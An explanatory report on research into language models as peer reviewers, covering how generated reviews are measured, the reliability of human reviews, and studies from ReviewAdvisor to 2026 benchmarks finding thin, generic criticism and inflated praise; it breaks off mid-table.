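# Where large language models fall short in critical evaluation

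## What a critical evaluation contains and how generated ones are measured

A large language model is a program trained on very large collections of text to produce text. People use these models to evaluate essays, computer code and, increasingly, scientific papers. Much of the research on how well they do this concerns peer review, in which researchers read a colleague's paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. A generated review is a language model's evaluation of a paper or other work. Since 2021, researchers have reported that generated reviews summarise a work well and comment on every expected topic, but often lack criticism of the central idea, questions that could change the verdict, and a judgement of their own.

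The two common ways to get a review from a model are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting gives the model written instructions, for example the paper together with a conference's reviewing guidelines, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the task, such as thousands of papers paired with the reviews people wrote about them. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers turned to fine-tuning partly because prompted models gave feedback that was too positive and too generic.

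### What a reviewer does besides describing

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest conferences in machine learning, a field where conference papers count for as much as journal articles. Its *2026 Reviewer Guide* defines the aim of a review as determining whether a paper brings enough value and new knowledge to its community. To do that, a reviewer has to identify the paper's goal, find its problems, decide which of them matter, ask the authors about anything still unclear, and recommend acceptance or rejection.

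An invented example shows how different these tasks are. Suppose a short paper describes a program that predicts which hospital patients will return within 30 days of going home. The researchers tried it on the records of 4,000 patients at one hospital, and its predictions were right for 85% of them. They conclude that hospitals should use the program to decide who stays longer. Four comments on this paper might read:

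- A summary sentence: "The paper presents a program that predicts readmission from patient records and reports 85% accuracy on 4,000 patients."
- A local criticism: "The paper does not explain how the program handles patients with missing blood tests."
- A high-level criticism: "The program predicts who will come back. Hospitals need to know who would benefit from a longer stay, and those may be different patients, so even perfect predictions would not support the conclusion."
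- A probing question: "What share of the patients came back? If it was about 15%, a rule that predicts that nobody ever returns would also be right 85% of the time."

The summary is accurate but doesn't assess the paper's quality. The local criticism concerns a detail that the authors could probably settle in a paragraph. High-level criticism addresses a work's framing, contribution, significance or acknowledged limits, and in this case no improvement in accuracy would answer it. A probing question is one whose answer could change the evaluation. If 15% of the patients came back, the main result is worthless, because the rule that nobody returns would be right 85% of the time. If 40% did, that rule would be right only 60% of the time, and the program has learned something. "Which software did you use?" only requests a missing detail, and hardly any answer to it would change the evaluation.

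Local criticisms can matter. If the missing blood tests belong mostly to the sickest patients, the gap could undermine the whole result. A reviewer therefore also has to prioritise, which means distinguishing the problems that decide a work's value from those that do not. ICLR asks reviewers to give one or two key reasons for their recommendation and to keep other advice separate. One of its two sample reviews opens with four reasons for rejecting a paper and ends with a list of 14 further improvements that "did not impact the score".

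Whether a problem is serious also depends on the kind of work. The *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another of the field's largest conferences, do not require experiments in a paper that mainly contributes proofs. A reviewer who correctly notes that such a paper has no experiments would therefore be wrong to call this its main weakness. This is one reason a review's polish is a poor guide to its quality. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) points out that a fluent, detailed review can miss the most important weakness, while a short question can reflect deep knowledge of a field.

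The verdict should follow from all this, but in a generated review it is hard to tell whether it does. An imitated judgement is a verdict that reads like a reasoned one but follows wording or habit more than the merits of the work. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem by having models produce a summary, critique, suggestions and decision as separate steps. Adjacent steps were fairly consistent with each other, but the earlier steps did not consistently support the final decision. The main analysis used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small and dated model by late-2026 standards, so the size of the problem may be quite different in current models.

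### The review form and open peer review

Most large machine learning conferences have reviewers fill in a form. The form in NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) starts with a summary, which should not critique the paper and which the authors should generally agree with. Reviewers then describe strengths and weaknesses, which they should think of as reasons to accept or reject the paper. They discuss its quality, clarity, significance and originality, and also score each from 1 to 4. Under "Questions", they list points, ideally three to five, on which the authors' response could change their opinion, and NeurIPS encourages them to state what would raise or lower their score. Finally, they give the paper an overall score from 1 to 6 and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5.

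A form like this makes it easy to score well on aspect coverage, the share of expected topics, such as novelty, soundness and clarity, that a review comments on. The sentence "The paper is clearly written" is enough to cover clarity. A model that fills in every field and mentions every topic will reach full coverage, even if none of its remarks would help someone decide about the paper.

Research on generated reviews needs human reviews for comparison, and for a long time most of those were not public. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, distinguish three policies. Under closed reviewing, which the International Conference on Machine Learning used until 2025, only the people handling a paper see its reviews. NeurIPS is partially open. It publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors release the reviews of rejected ones. ICLR is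 fully open and publishes everything, including rejected papers, on the OpenReview website.

Many studies use ICLR mainly because it makes rejected papers public as well as accepted ones. With only accepted papers, researchers could not test whether a model recognises a weak one. ICLR also provides a large amount of data. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) collected over 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025 alone, all under a licence that permits reuse. Because the ICLR review form has separate fields for weaknesses and questions, researchers can compare human questions directly with generated ones.

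The data have flaws. Authors revise their papers during review, and according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), ICLR 2026 did not preserve the PDFs that reviewers originally saw. A model that reads the current version may seem to have missed a problem that the authors have already fixed. This does not affect every study, since Kargaran and colleagues describe archived PDFs for 2024 and 2025 as publicly available. A broader concern is that most datasets come from machine learning and language processing, as Wu and colleagues note, and findings there may not carry over to medicine or physics. Reviews are becoming public in other fields, though. In June 2025, *Nature* announced that it would publish the reviews of all the papers it accepts.

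### Ways to measure a generated review

Many studies start by splitting each review into review items, each of which is one criticism of one specific aspect of a work. Researchers can then match, label or grade the items, but each method misses something.

Overlap with human comments is the most obvious measure. Yuan and colleagues split the human and generated critiques into single weaknesses, paired those with sufficiently similar wording, and counted the fraction of human weaknesses that were matched. But a correct criticism that no human raised gets no credit, and a match on a trivial point counts as much as a match on a fatal one. In the hospital example, a critique that includes a question about blood tests could score higher than one that identifies the flaw in the conclusion, if the human reviewers had missed that flaw. Human reviewers do not overlap much with each other either. *On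 the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and found that one human reviewer raises only 25.8% of the items that another raises about the same paper.

Agreement with human scores is easier to compute. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers held out one human reviewer per paper and measured how close that person's score came to the average of the others, with 1 being a perfect match. They then did the same for language models. Over 504 ICLR 2026 papers, the humans averaged 0.835 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, so the model agreed with the humans better than another human did. But the measure favours scores near the middle of the range. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a reviewer who gave every paper 0.5 without reading it would reach at least 0.8 whenever the human average lay between 0.3 and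 0.7. *Style over Substance?* also cautions that good agreement does not rule out a bias towards particular wording.

Models and humans can also give similar scores for different reasons. For *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers from the same conference. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. None distinguished the papers that ICLR selected for talks from those it selected for posters, while the median human rating was 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, since their ratings inform the conference's choice. The models' reviews more often criticized missing comparisons with earlier methods, while the human reviews more often criticized computing costs.

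Researchers also label each review comment by its topic, by whether it is local or high-level, or by the kind of question it contains, and compare the proportions in human and generated reviews. This is the most direct way to test whether high-level criticism is missing, but it can't show whether the criticism is right, because a baseless attack on a paper's framing still counts as high-level.

Judging whether a criticism is correct requires someone who knows the subject. Kim and colleagues asked scientists to judge whether each criticism in a review was correct, then whether the correct ones were significant, and finally whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. Expert ratings of single criticisms are slow and expensive, and experts disagree. The ratings also cover only what is in the review, so four correct and significant criticisms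 get full marks even if the reviewer missed a fifth problem serious enough to reject the paper.

Researchers can address that gap with planted flaws, which are errors they insert into a paper to test whether a reviewer finds them. They then know in advance what the review should contain. The method tests only for errors that somebody thought of inserting, and some are much easier to insert than others. In the hospital paper, changing 85% to 58% in one table takes a moment, but planting a confusion between patients who return and patients who would benefit from staying requires rewriting the argument. A reviewer that objects to nearly everything will also find most planted flaws, so a fair test needs the unaltered paper as a control.

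A much simpler approach is to ask readers which reviews they prefer or find helpful. Wu and colleagues describe a small pilot from 2023 in which ten participants gave reviews by GPT-4 and by humans the same average helpfulness rating. Such ratings matter if the purpose is to help authors revise. They are a weak test of critical evaluation, because readers who do not know about a flaw cannot notice that a review fails to mention it, and clear, courteous writing is pleasant to read whatever its content.

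To reduce this human work, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades or classifies reviews. Among the known biases of model judges, Wu and colleagues list a preference for longer answers and for certain styles, which is a problem when the reviews being tested are long and polished. In *PRISM* (2026), 15 senior researchers checked one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on 25 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for identifying which aspect a comment was about, but only 0.33 each for rating novelty and the severity of a flaw. The severity ratings never differed by more than one step, and *PRISM* treats the disagreements as minor. That seems too generous, because one step may separate a fatal flaw from a repairable one. A stronger judge might do better, but any study that relies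 on a model judge for prioritisation needs this kind of check.

### Why human reviews are an imperfect standard

Several of these methods treat human reviews as the right answer. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers tested how reliable such reviews are by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analysed the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported the second.

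| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The last two rows are consistent because most submissions are rejected by both committees, which keeps overall disagreement low. The committees agreed much less often on papers that at least one of them accepted. Their decisions were still far from random, since committees that accepted papers by lottery at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of submissions. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from the public scores of ICLR 2017 to 2025 that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers, and found no robust trend over time. That range may be somewhat low, since the same method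 underestimated the disagreement in the 2021 experiment.

To find out why committees differ, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior members who had handled the disputed papers of 2021. In 48% of the answers, the paper was a borderline case with no real disagreement. In other cases, there was a real dispute about how much a contribution was worth, or only one committee had noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof. Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into three parts: one shared by all reviewers of the paper, one for the individual reviewer's general leniency, and one for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. With leniency removed, about half of the remaining variation (1.27 out of 2.55) came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share.

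Public scores understate this disagreement. ICLR reviewers can read each other's reviews and revise their scores before the decision, and Kargaran and colleagues found that the average gap between reviewers shrinks by 9 to 10% during this process. A model that matches the final scores is therefore matching scores that have already moved closer together.

A mismatch between a generated review and one human review is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and any figure for agreement should be reported with the figure for two humans. More consistent reviewers would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting their references. The committees would agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that when errors are unavoidable, some variation may be useful because it keeps one type of paper from losing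 out every time. A conference that gave all its papers to a single language model would lose that protection.

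## A 2021 review generator and its GPT-4 successors

Researchers were already building programs to write peer reviews, and finding faults in the results, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?*, which Weizhe Yuan, Pengfei Liu and Graham Neubig released in January 2021, introduced a system called ReviewAdvisor and described three faults in its reviews. The reviews lacked high-level understanding of the paper, contained few questions, and imitated common phrases from human reviews. In the journal version, Yuan, Liu and Neubig (2022) concluded that the technology was not ready for high-stakes reviewing.

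### How ReviewAdvisor worked

Yuan, Liu and Neubig treated reviewing as a kind of summarisation, in which the reviewer sums up a paper's core idea and comments critically on several aspects of it. They collected 28,119 reviews of 8,877 papers from ICLR (2017 to 2020) and NeurIPS (2016 to 2019). All 3,333 rejected papers came from ICLR.

They then labelled the parts of each review that covered any of eight aspects: summary, motivation or impact, originality, soundness, substance, replicability, comparison with other work, and clarity. Six students labelled 1,000 reviews by hand and marked each comment, except summaries, as positive or negative. The team used these reviews to train BERT, a language model suited to classifying text, and had it label the rest. In a check of 300 samples, about 93% of the labels were correct, and they captured about 85% of the aspects present.

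BART, the model that wrote the reviews, is tiny by current standards. It could read only 1,024 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), while the average paper ran to nearly 6,800 words. ReviewAdvisor therefore worked in two steps:

1. It extracted sentences from the paper. One method looked for sentences with informative keywords such as "propose" and kept a varied selection that fit the limit. Another used only the introduction, and a third combined the keyword selection with the abstract.
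2. BART turned the extract into a review. The team started from a version of BART that could already summarise news articles and fine-tuned it on about 20,700 pairs of papers and human reviews.

The team trained two versions of BART for each extraction method, which produced six systems in total. One version only wrote reviews, while the other also predicted which aspect each word belonged to.

### What the 2021 results support

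A program could measure aspect coverage on all the test papers, but other measures required human judgement, and the team applied these to only 28 papers. An author of each paper judged whether the summary was correct and whether the reviewer's evidence was valid.

Informativeness measures the share of negative comments that come with any evidence, and constructiveness measures the share of that evidence that is valid. Suppose a review of the hospital paper from the previous section says that the study is too small because it covers only 400 patients, when it covers 4,000. This criticism counts as informative because it gives evidence, but not as constructive because the evidence is false.

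A review scores 1 for recommendation accuracy if it agrees with the conference's decision, −1 if it recommends the opposite and 0 if it is neutral. The table shows the average score multiplied by 100.

| Measure | Human reviews | Generated reviews (range over six versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | 49.85% | 50.37% to 63.96% |
| Summary accuracy | 90.77% | 69.64% to 92.86% |
| Informativeness | 97.97% | 98.21% to 100% |
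| Constructiveness | 75.67% | 32.51% to 43.78% |
| Recommendation accuracy | 30.32 | −38.46 to −11.54 |
| Questions per review | 2.04 | 0.32 (single average) |

The generated reviews had the form of good reviews. They covered about four to five of the eight aspects, compared with four in human reviews, and supported nearly every criticism with evidence, but most of that evidence was invalid. The summaries were much better, although the version with the widest coverage, 63.96%, had the lowest summary accuracy, 69.64%.

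Yuan, Liu and Neubig based the first fault, a lack of high-level understanding, on the systems' scores for constructiveness and recommendation accuracy. Even the best versions trailed human reviewers by about 32 points on constructiveness and 42 on recommendation accuracy. The negative accuracy scores mean that the systems made more wrong recommendations than right ones, though with so few papers, the best score reflects a difference of only about three recommendations. The comparison again favours the human reviewers, because they had influenced the decisions.

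These numbers show that the system could not tell good papers from bad ones or support its criticisms. They do not show how much of its criticism was high-level, because nobody sorted the comments that way and invalid evidence can just as easily concern a missing detail. Much of the failure can be explained by BART's input, which left out most of the paper. The keyword method tended to pick sentences from the beginning and end, where authors describe their contributions. A person who had read only those sentences would also struggle to find a flaw in the experiments.

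The evidence for imitation is more direct. The sentence "The paper is well-written and easy to follow" appeared in over 90% of the generated reviews. Yuan, Liu and Neubig attribute this to the training data, where that exact sentence already occurred in more than 10% of cases. The sentence also inflates aspect coverage. It covers clarity, one of eight aspects, which adds 12.5 percentage points, while the best version's entire lead over human reviewers was 14.11 points.

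The generated reviews also contain few questions, roughly one for every three reviews. This count includes requests for minor details, so it doesn't show how many of the human or generated questions were probing.

### GPT-4 and the comments of human reviewers

GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, could read far more of a paper and write a review from instructions alone. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had it comment on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions. According to the study's 2023 preprint, GPT-4 received the first 6,500 tokens of each paper, without the figures. This covered the whole of the average ICLR paper but only just over half of the average paper from the *Nature* family. GPT-4 then wrote an outline covering significance and novelty, reasons to accept,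 reasons to reject, and suggestions for improvement.

The researchers also used GPT-4 to compare this feedback with human reviews, by extracting the criticisms from each review and matching those that made the same point. For *Nature*-family papers, 30.85% of GPT-4's criticisms matched one from a given human reviewer, compared with 28.58% when both reviewers were human. For ICLR papers, the figures were 39.23% and 35.25%. Four people compared the reviews of 400 *Nature*-family papers by hand and found 28% and 25%, so the result does not depend on using GPT-4 for the matching.

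GPT-4 was more likely to raise a problem if several human reviewers had raised it too. For ICLR papers, it found 15.39% of the criticisms that only one reviewer had made and 39.33% of those that at least three had made. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can identify major problems. That seems right, but GPT-4 still missed about 60% of the criticisms that three or more reviewers had made.

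The topics also differed. On ICLR papers, GPT-4 was 2.19 times as likely as humans to ask for experiments on more datasets, while humans were 6.71 times as likely as GPT-4 to ask for ablation experiments, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. GPT-4 raised novelty 10.69 times less often than humans did, even though its instructions asked for a section on significance and novelty. However, the analysis counted only criticisms, so GPT-4 may have discussed novelty often but rarely criticized it.

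Two sample comments in the preprint both concern novelty but differ in severity. A human reviewer doubted that a new combination of existing techniques was significant enough for ICLR. GPT-4 suggested that another paper "could be more explicit in explaining the novelty" of its method. The human's criticism is high-level and could lead to rejection, while the authors could address GPT-4's by rewriting a paragraph. These are only two examples, but they illustrate why counting the topics reviews raise can understate the gap between GPT-4 and human reviewers.

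Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers in AI and computational biology to rate GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. A majority, 57.4%, found it helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found it more helpful than the feedback of at least some human reviewers. But the 82.4% includes the 41.9% who rated it "less helpful than many" human reviews but more helpful than some. This group and the 17.5% who gave the lowest rating together make up most of the participants, so most considered the feedback less helpful than that of many human reviewers.

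Participants complained most about vagueness, and 35.1% rated the feedback much less specific than most human reviews. One wrote that the feedback lacked "in-depth critique of model architecture and design". The participants volunteered, so they may have been more interested in AI feedback than most researchers. Still, their answers are good evidence that authors can find a review useful even when it lacks depth.

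### Expert annotation of deficient sentences

Neither overlap nor perceived usefulness shows whether a particular comment is sound. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* with ReviewCritique, a dataset in which experts judged reviews sentence by sentence. It contains 380 human reviews of 100 natural language processing (NLP) papers. For 20 of these papers, 10 accepted and 10 rejected, it also contains 60 reviews by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus.

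The 40 annotators all had publications and reviewing experience in the field. They marked a sentence as deficient if it misread the paper, offered no constructive feedback, was overly subjective or emotional, or criticised the paper without evidence. Two annotators independently annotated each paper's reviews, and a senior researcher resolved their disagreements.

The annotators found 13.97% of the generated sentences deficient, compared with 6.27% of the human ones. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain. Du and colleagues gave the generated reviews to a separate group of annotators to hide that a model had written them, and this group may have been stricter or more lenient. The generated reviews also covered only a fifth of the papers.

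Among the deficient generated sentences, 30.49% asked for work outside the paper's scope, such as tests in more languages, compared with 4.35% of the deficient human sentences. Human reviewers more often overlooked something the paper stated. Misunderstandings made up roughly 1.4% of all sentences in both groups. The models made fewer inexpert statements than the human reviewers, but Du and colleagues attribute this to generic comments that avoided technical claims.

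The models also repeated the authors' claims uncritically. In their lists of strengths, 53.2% of the sentences merely rephrased the submission, and most of the others drew on the abstract and introduction. Human reviewers of the same papers questioned 34.5% of these strengths for accepted papers and 51.9% for rejected ones. ReviewAdvisor had relied on similar parts of the paper because its input could not hold much more. The 2024 models received the full body text, so an input limit cannot explain why their praise stayed so close to the authors' own descriptions.

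Du and colleagues also measured how specific the reviews were. Their score falls when sentences with a similar meaning recur within a review or across reviews of different papers. Human reviews scored 6.04, compared with 4.09 for Claude 3 Opus, 3.82 for Gemini 1.5 and 3.34 for GPT-4. The models' lower scores appear to contradict a test by Liang and colleagues, who compared GPT-4's feedback on one paper with human reviews of another. For *Nature* family journals, this mismatch reduced the overlap between GPT-4's comments and the human ones from 30.85% to 0.43%, and they concluded that the feedback was specific to each paper.

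The two results are compatible. The swapping test shows that the criticisms GPT-4 shared with human reviewers were mostly specific to the paper, but it provides little evidence about the others. A generic request for more datasets that no human reviewer makes would go unmatched both before and after the swap, so it would not affect the result. In the *Nature* family, over 40% of GPT-4's criticisms matched none from the human reviewers, so many of those could have been generic.

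Using several models did not add much variety either. Reviews of the same paper by different models scored between 70 and 71 on a measure of similarity in meaning, while those by different humans scored 59.15. An editor who asks three models for reviews may therefore get three very similar ones.

### What had changed by 2024

Summaries had become dependable. Du and colleagues' annotators marked only 0.19% of all generated sentences as inaccurate summaries, compared with 0.36% of sentences in human reviews. Criticism had probably become more accurate too, but the studies' results can't be compared directly. The ReviewAdvisor paper measured what share of the evidence behind negative comments was valid, while Du and colleagues counted deficient sentences in the whole review, including the summary and the praise.

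The models no longer relied on one stock sentence, but they still praised the writing of every paper, including three of the 20 papers (15%) whose writing the human reviewers and the senior reviewer all found unclear. Copying from a fine-tuning set cannot explain the praise, because Du and colleagues prompted general-purpose models with instructions and two sample reviews.

The verdicts had not improved much. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models gave accepted papers an average of 7.43 and rejected ones 7.47, while human reviewers gave them 6.41 and 4.81. This finding is now partly out of date, since the newer models in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's 2026 comparison did rate accepted papers higher than rejected ones.

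The two 2024 studies do not show whether generated reviews still asked too few questions, because neither counted questions and neither used a review template with a section for them. A model filling in such a template may ask few questions only because nobody requested them, so a fair test has to give models the same questions field that human reviewers receive.

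## Full summaries and thin criticism in reviews of 1,683 papers

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, had five language models review 1,683 papers from ICLR (2024 and 2025) and NeurIPS (2023 and 2024). The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. People had written 6,495 reviews of these papers, and each model wrote as many reviews of a paper as people had. The models received each paper's full main text and a prompt based on the conferences' guidelines. The prompt asked for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and ratings, the same fields that human reviewers filled in.

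Most of the models praised papers at greater length than the human reviewers did, but their criticism was usually much thinner and barely changed with the quality of the paper.

### How a review becomes a graph

Li and colleagues wanted to compare clearly good papers with clearly weak ones, so they first removed papers on which the human reviewers disagreed. For each paper, they calculated the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of their spread. They drew a smooth curve showing how common each value was and used the curve's second dip as the cutoff. The first dip was at about zero, so a cutoff there would have kept only papers whose reviewers all gave the same score.

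They then ranked papers by score and labeled the top 2.5% good, the middle 2.5% borderline and the bottom 2.5% weak. The final set has 296 good, 685 borderline and 702 weak papers. All but 51 of the weak papers come from ICLR, probably because NeurIPS makes few rejected papers public.

Next, they turned each section of each review into a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and the relations between them. A program called PL-Marker found the scientific entities in the text and sorted them into six types: tasks, methods, metrics, materials (such as datasets), generic terms and other scientific terms. It also identified relations between them, such as "used for", "part of" and "compare".

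One example is the summary of the hospital paper from the first section, "The paper presents a program that predicts readmission from patient records and reports 85% accuracy on 4,000 patients." A plausible graph of this sentence has four entities: the program (a method), readmission prediction (a task), patient records (a material) and accuracy (a metric). It has three relations: the records are used for the program, the program is used for the prediction, and accuracy is used to evaluate the program.

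Li and colleagues calculated four numbers from each graph:

- The number of entities, here 4.
- The number of relations, here 3.
- The average number of relations per entity. Each relation counts for both of the entities it connects, so this is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5.
- The label entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of entities of each type. It is 0 if all entities have the same type and rises as the types become more varied. With four types at 25% each, it is log 4, or about 1.39.

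They also checked whether each entity appeared in the paper under review. If it did not, it must have come from the reviewer's own knowledge or reasoning, or at least the reviewer's choice of words.

### Criticism of good and weak papers

The clearest results come from ICLR 2025. The table shows the average number of entities in the strengths and weaknesses sections of a review.

| | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers |
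|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, human reviews | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 |
| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Strengths, human reviews | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 |

In the weaknesses sections of their reviews, human reviewers named 50% more entities for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o named 5.7% more. The gap between them therefore widened, with GPT-4o naming 59% fewer entities than the human reviewers for good papers and 71% fewer for weak ones. Llama 3.3 named fewer still, 73% to 82% below the human level.

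The strengths sections show the opposite gap. GPT-4o named 15.74% more entities than human reviewers in its praise of good papers, and every other model except Llama 3.3 also named more. GPT-4o named about twice as many as the human reviewers in its praise of weak papers. For a weak paper, human reviewers named about four times as many entities in the weaknesses as in the strengths. GPT-4o named only about half as many.

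The comparison favours the human reviewers because their own scores decided which papers counted as good or weak. Reviewers who give a paper a low score usually write more about its weaknesses to justify the score, so some increase in criticism for weak papers was almost guaranteed for the humans but not for the models. Removing the disputed papers probably also made the human trend look steeper. Even so, a difference of 5.7% is very small for papers from opposite ends of the ranking.

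### Why summaries stay close to the paper

Li and colleagues also measured how closely each part of a review resembled each part of the paper. An embedding model turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two passages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

In both human and generated reviews, summaries and strengths resembled the paper more than weaknesses and questions did. This is expected, since authors describe their method and its advantages in the paper. They rarely mention missing experiments or earlier work with the same idea, so reviewers have to supply those points themselves.

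The entity counts support this explanation. In one set of reviews, the human summaries contained about 41 entities from outside the paper for every 100 from inside it, and the figure rose to more than 60 in the weaknesses and questions. GPT-4o's figure rose more steeply, from about 24 in its summaries to roughly 70 or more in its weaknesses and questions.

GPT-4o's summaries stayed closer to the paper than the human ones did in all four sets of reviews. A summary is supposed to be faithful, and an entity from outside the paper could even be a mistake. Closeness becomes a problem in the strengths section, where a reviewer should decide whether a claimed advantage is real. GPT-4o did bring in outside material when it criticised a paper. But a vague word such as "scalability" and the name of a competing method both count as outside material, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much the model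 knew.

### What entity counts miss

Li and colleagues did not adjust their entity counts for length, and longer texts usually name more entities. GPT-4o may have named few entities in its weaknesses sections simply because those sections were short. Label entropy does not solve this problem, because a text with three entities cannot cover six types. But length can't explain the whole result. If human reviewers wrote more about the problems of weak papers and GPT-4o did not, that is a real difference in how they responded to the papers.

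Scoring reviews by entity count can also favor the wrong kind of criticism. Suppose a reviewer of the hospital paper asks the researchers to compare their program with logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and to report precision, recall and calibration. That request names about seven entities. The strongest objection to the paper, that the patients who will come back may not be the ones who would benefit from a longer stay, needs at most two or three technical terms, so its graph would be nearly empty.

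Li and colleagues conclude that models consistently fall short in raising substantive questions. Yet for ICLR 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash named between 129% and 139% more entities in its questions than human reviewers did, depending on the quality of the paper. Gemini's questions were therefore more than twice as rich as human ones by the same measure that makes GPT-4o's criticism look thin. We can't tell from entity counts whether those questions were excellent or were long lists of requests for details.

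The study provides good evidence that GPT-4o wrote little criticism and did little to adapt it to each paper. The evidence about the depth of that criticism is much weaker, and the conclusion about questions does not hold for every model. Li and colleagues also used a single prompt and acknowledge that a different one might have changed the results.

### Which topics models criticise

Two reviews can mention the same number of entities but discuss very different things. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Mind the Blind Spots*, compares the topics directly. The study covers 685 rejected papers from ICLR 2021 to 2024 and eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It excludes accepted papers because OpenReview shows the versions their authors revised after the reviews.

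For the human reviews, they started with the meta-review, in which a senior member of the conference summarises the reviews and explains the decision. They extracted the strengths and weaknesses it listed and added details from the individual reviews. This should capture the points that mattered most, and it leaves out many of the minor remarks a single reviewer might make.

The researchers then used the model o3-mini to give each point two labels. The target is the part of the work under discussion, such as the problem, the method, the experiments or the prior research. The aspect is the quality that the reviewer assesses: impact, novelty, clarity or validity. For example, a criticism that the experiments lack an important baseline has the target "experiment" and the aspect "validity". The model's agreement with two of the researchers was 0.85 for targets and 0.86 for aspects, where 1 is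 perfect agreement.

Both the models and the human reviewers concentrated on methods, experiments and validity, but the models did so more heavily. The models often neglected prior research, including whether a paper was properly compared with earlier work. They differed most from the human reviewers on novelty, which the models often praised but rarely criticised, while the reviewers did both.

Shin and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's topics that the human reviewers also raised with the share of the human reviewers' topics that the model raised. They give detailed scores for three models. For criticism of novelty, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini each scored 0.12 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.01. All three scored 0.95 for criticism of validity.

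A model could achieve the second result without reading the papers, so it may not reflect good judgement. Suppose a model criticises the validity of every paper and human reviewers do so for a share p of them. The model never misses a case, and a share p of its criticisms match, so its F1 score is 2p / (1 + p). If p is 0.9, the score is about 0.95. For praise of novelty, all three models scored exactly 0.66, which is what a model would score by praising every paper's novelty if human reviewers praised about half. The identical scores suggest that the models did roughly this, even though the conference had rejected all of these papers.

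This helps explain why Liang and colleagues, who counted only criticisms, found that GPT-4 rarely raised novelty. Shin and colleagues also counted praise, and found that newer models did discuss novelty, mostly to praise it.

One likely reason is that the models saw only the paper, which explains at length why its idea is new. To show that the idea is old, a reviewer has to know the earlier work. Human reviewers know their field and can search for related papers. The results therefore show how models behave without access to the literature, and a model that can search it might do better.

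Shin and colleagues also report that models made a fairly constant number of points whatever the paper, with about as many strengths as weaknesses. Human reviews had around twice as many weaknesses as strengths. The models' steady number of points agrees with the flat entity counts that Li and colleagues found, but the prompt may be partly responsible. Its template had three blank entries for strengths and three for weaknesses, and the two Llama models, which averaged 3.17 strengths and 3.15 weaknesses, may simply have been filling it in. However, o1-mini averaged more than five of each.

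The study did not check whether any point was correct. Two criticisms with the same labels can be very different, so agreement on topics is an upper limit on agreement about content.

### Newer models and larger counts

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether these patterns persist, although neither includes the strongest models of late 2026. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) collects 11,000 reviews that five models generated for 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Four of the models are general-purpose, and the fifth, OpenReviewer, is a small Llama model fine-tuned on human reviews.

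For papers from 2025, the researchers split reviews into individual strengths and weaknesses, then used a language model to check which points from the human reviews also appeared in the generated ones.

| | Strengths per review | Weaknesses per review | Human weaknesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.74 | 5.58 | – |
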